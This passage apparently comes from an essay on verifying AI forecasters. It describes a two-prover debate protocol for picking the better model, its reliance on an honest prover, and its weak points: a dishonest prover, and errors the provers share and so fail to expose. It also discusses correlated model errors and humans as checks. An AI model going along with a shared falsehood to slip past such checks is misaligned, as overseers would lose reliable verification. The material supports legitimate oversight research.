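1. The provers count the disagreements. Each states the total and the number in each half of the list. If one falsely claims 400, at least one of its two smaller numbers must also be false, and the other prover points to it. The tester then asks for the numbers in the two quarters of that half, and so on. After ten rounds only one question remains, and a look at the models' answers to it exposes the lie.

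2. The tester draws a disagreement at random. It picks a number from 1 to 300, say 137, and the provers name the 137th question on which the models disagree. To confirm this, the tester has them count the disagreements before it, using the procedure from the first step. The tester repeats the draw until it has a large enough sample.

3. Both provers give the true answer to each question in the sample. If they agree, the tester accepts their answer. The first time they differ, the tester checks the truth and from then on relies on the prover who was right. The tester can settle disputes about the models' own answers in the same way, so the whole protocol needs at most one check.

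4. The tester picks the model with fewer wrong answers in the sample.

The tester can ignore the questions on which the models agree, because the models are either both right or both wrong on them. This makes the method practical when disagreements are very rare. A list of about a trillion questions needs only 40 rounds of halving, and the tester never has to search it for the few questions on which the models disagree.

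For any small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, Canetti and colleagues guarantee that the chosen model's error rate is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better model, with probability at least $1-\beta$. If one model errs more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as often as the other, the better one is wrong on fewer than $1/(2+\varepsilon)$ of the questions on which they disagree. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is 47.6%, which is so close to half that the sample has to be large. Their formula gives about 21,000 questions for a 5% risk of failure. If the tester will accept a model with up to twice the better one's error rate, about 430 questions are enough. When some errors are worse than others, the factor in the guarantee becomes $3+\varepsilon$.

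The provers do most of the computation. In general they may have to go through every possible question, and Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about hard computing problems, no general method can avoid this kind of heavy computation. It becomes manageable in special cases, such as when each model's answer depends on only a few known features of the question.

The protocol assumes an honest prover for the same reason that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's theorem assumes an informed forecaster. The tester doesn't know whom to trust, but can find out from a disagreement because one of the two is right. Without that assumption, the protocol can fail at the third step, because the tester accepts a falsehood without a check if both provers believe it. Provers with errors like those on Kim and colleagues' first leaderboard would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions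 that both got wrong.

Canetti and colleagues suggest that the tester could rely on incentives instead of honesty, by rewarding a prover for exposing the other's errors. They note that a related protocol for checking computations is already in commercial use with competing provers. But a reward cannot make a prover expose an error that it also makes.

Forecasting also lacks the easy check that the protocol depends on. A tester can't look up next year's weather, and when the day comes, rain is compatible with both a 40% and a 70% forecast. Canetti and colleagues prove that, even for questions with definite answers, the tester needs many more answers if the questions are random than if it can choose which ones to check. With random questions, getting within $\eta$ of the better model's error rate takes a number of answers proportional to $1/\eta$.

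The method works better for checking the facts behind a forecast than for checking the forecast itself. Two AI forecasters might disagree about an election because they disagree about what the latest poll found, and the tester can look that up. Similarly, the supervising agent in Alur and colleagues' system reads the other agents' reasoning, identifies where they disagree and searches for information that could settle the disagreement.

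### People as the check on a stronger AI

If an AI forecasts better than any person available, the human it is compared with is the uninformed party. Beating that human shows only that the AI is the better of the two. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads can likewise beat a rival who says 10%, even though both are wrong.

An AI and a human forecaster can both fail a cross-calibration test, but the test can't reveal gaps in the AI's knowledge that the human shares. If the human knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, a cross-calibration test is no harder for a well-calibrated AI to pass than a calibration test it takes alone.

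A person who forecasts worse than an AI overall can still expose an error by knowing one thing that the AI's forecasts don't account for. Suppose the AI forecasts 90% on 1,000 questions and the event happens on 865 of them, well within the AI's interval of 80–100%. A human agrees on 900 of these questions but forecasts 40–60% on the other 100, where the event happens only 55 times. The AI fails on those 100 questions, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation because 55% is more than six standard deviations below 80%. The human could still be much worse than the AI on every other kind of question.

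Experiments with AI models suggest that weaker forecasters often have knowledge that stronger ones lack. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones that had already been trained on the task. The smaller model got some questions right that the larger one got wrong even after training on the true answers. When trained on the smaller model's answers instead, the larger one answered 42% of these questions correctly. The larger models also improved more when the two models' earlier mistakes were less similar.

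It is less clear how much people's mistakes differ from those of AI models, which learned largely from human writing. Spiro compared average errors by topic and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' biases and those of the Metaculus community before ChatGPT appeared. That figure is based on only five topics and is not quite statistically significant.

People also become less useful as a check if they consult the AI first. Spiro looked for this effect on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards those of the models, but no more than expected if both were moving towards the truth. But the test had only about a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant effect of the size Spiro estimated, and the later forecasts date from early 2023, when few forecasters can have depended on AI. A tester who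 wants an independent human opinion should therefore collect it before people see the AI's forecast.

### How far to rely on such checks

AI checks cost little to run, and a disagreement is useful even if no forecaster is informed. If two models give 30% and 70% for the same event, the tester knows before the outcome that at least one is wrong by 20 points or more. A tester with thousands of forecasts and only a few hours of an expert's time could have the expert review the largest disagreements first. Even a flawed AI check is better than none for this purpose, because the tester uses it only to find possible errors.

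The danger lies in treating agreement as confirmation. If the errors of $N$ forecasters have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging their forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts would. The errors here are departures from the true probabilities, which nobody can observe directly. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth about 1.8 independent forecasters, and no number of models is worth more than two. A report that ten models agree could therefore sound much more convincing than it is.

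Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve. This makes the problem worse, because people will also find it harder to spot the mistakes of better models and will be tempted to leave the checking to other models. The evidence for this trend comes from exam questions, and some capable models still differ from the rest in the forecasts that Aitchison and colleagues studied. But a tester can't assume that models from different companies are independent.

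The most accurate model available may be a poor checker if it lacks the same information as the AI it checks. Suppose an AI lacks a crucial fact on each of 100 questions. A second AI, more accurate overall, lacks the same fact on 90 of them, while a less accurate human specialist lacks it on 30. The second AI can expose at most 10 of the resulting errors, while the specialist can expose up to 70.
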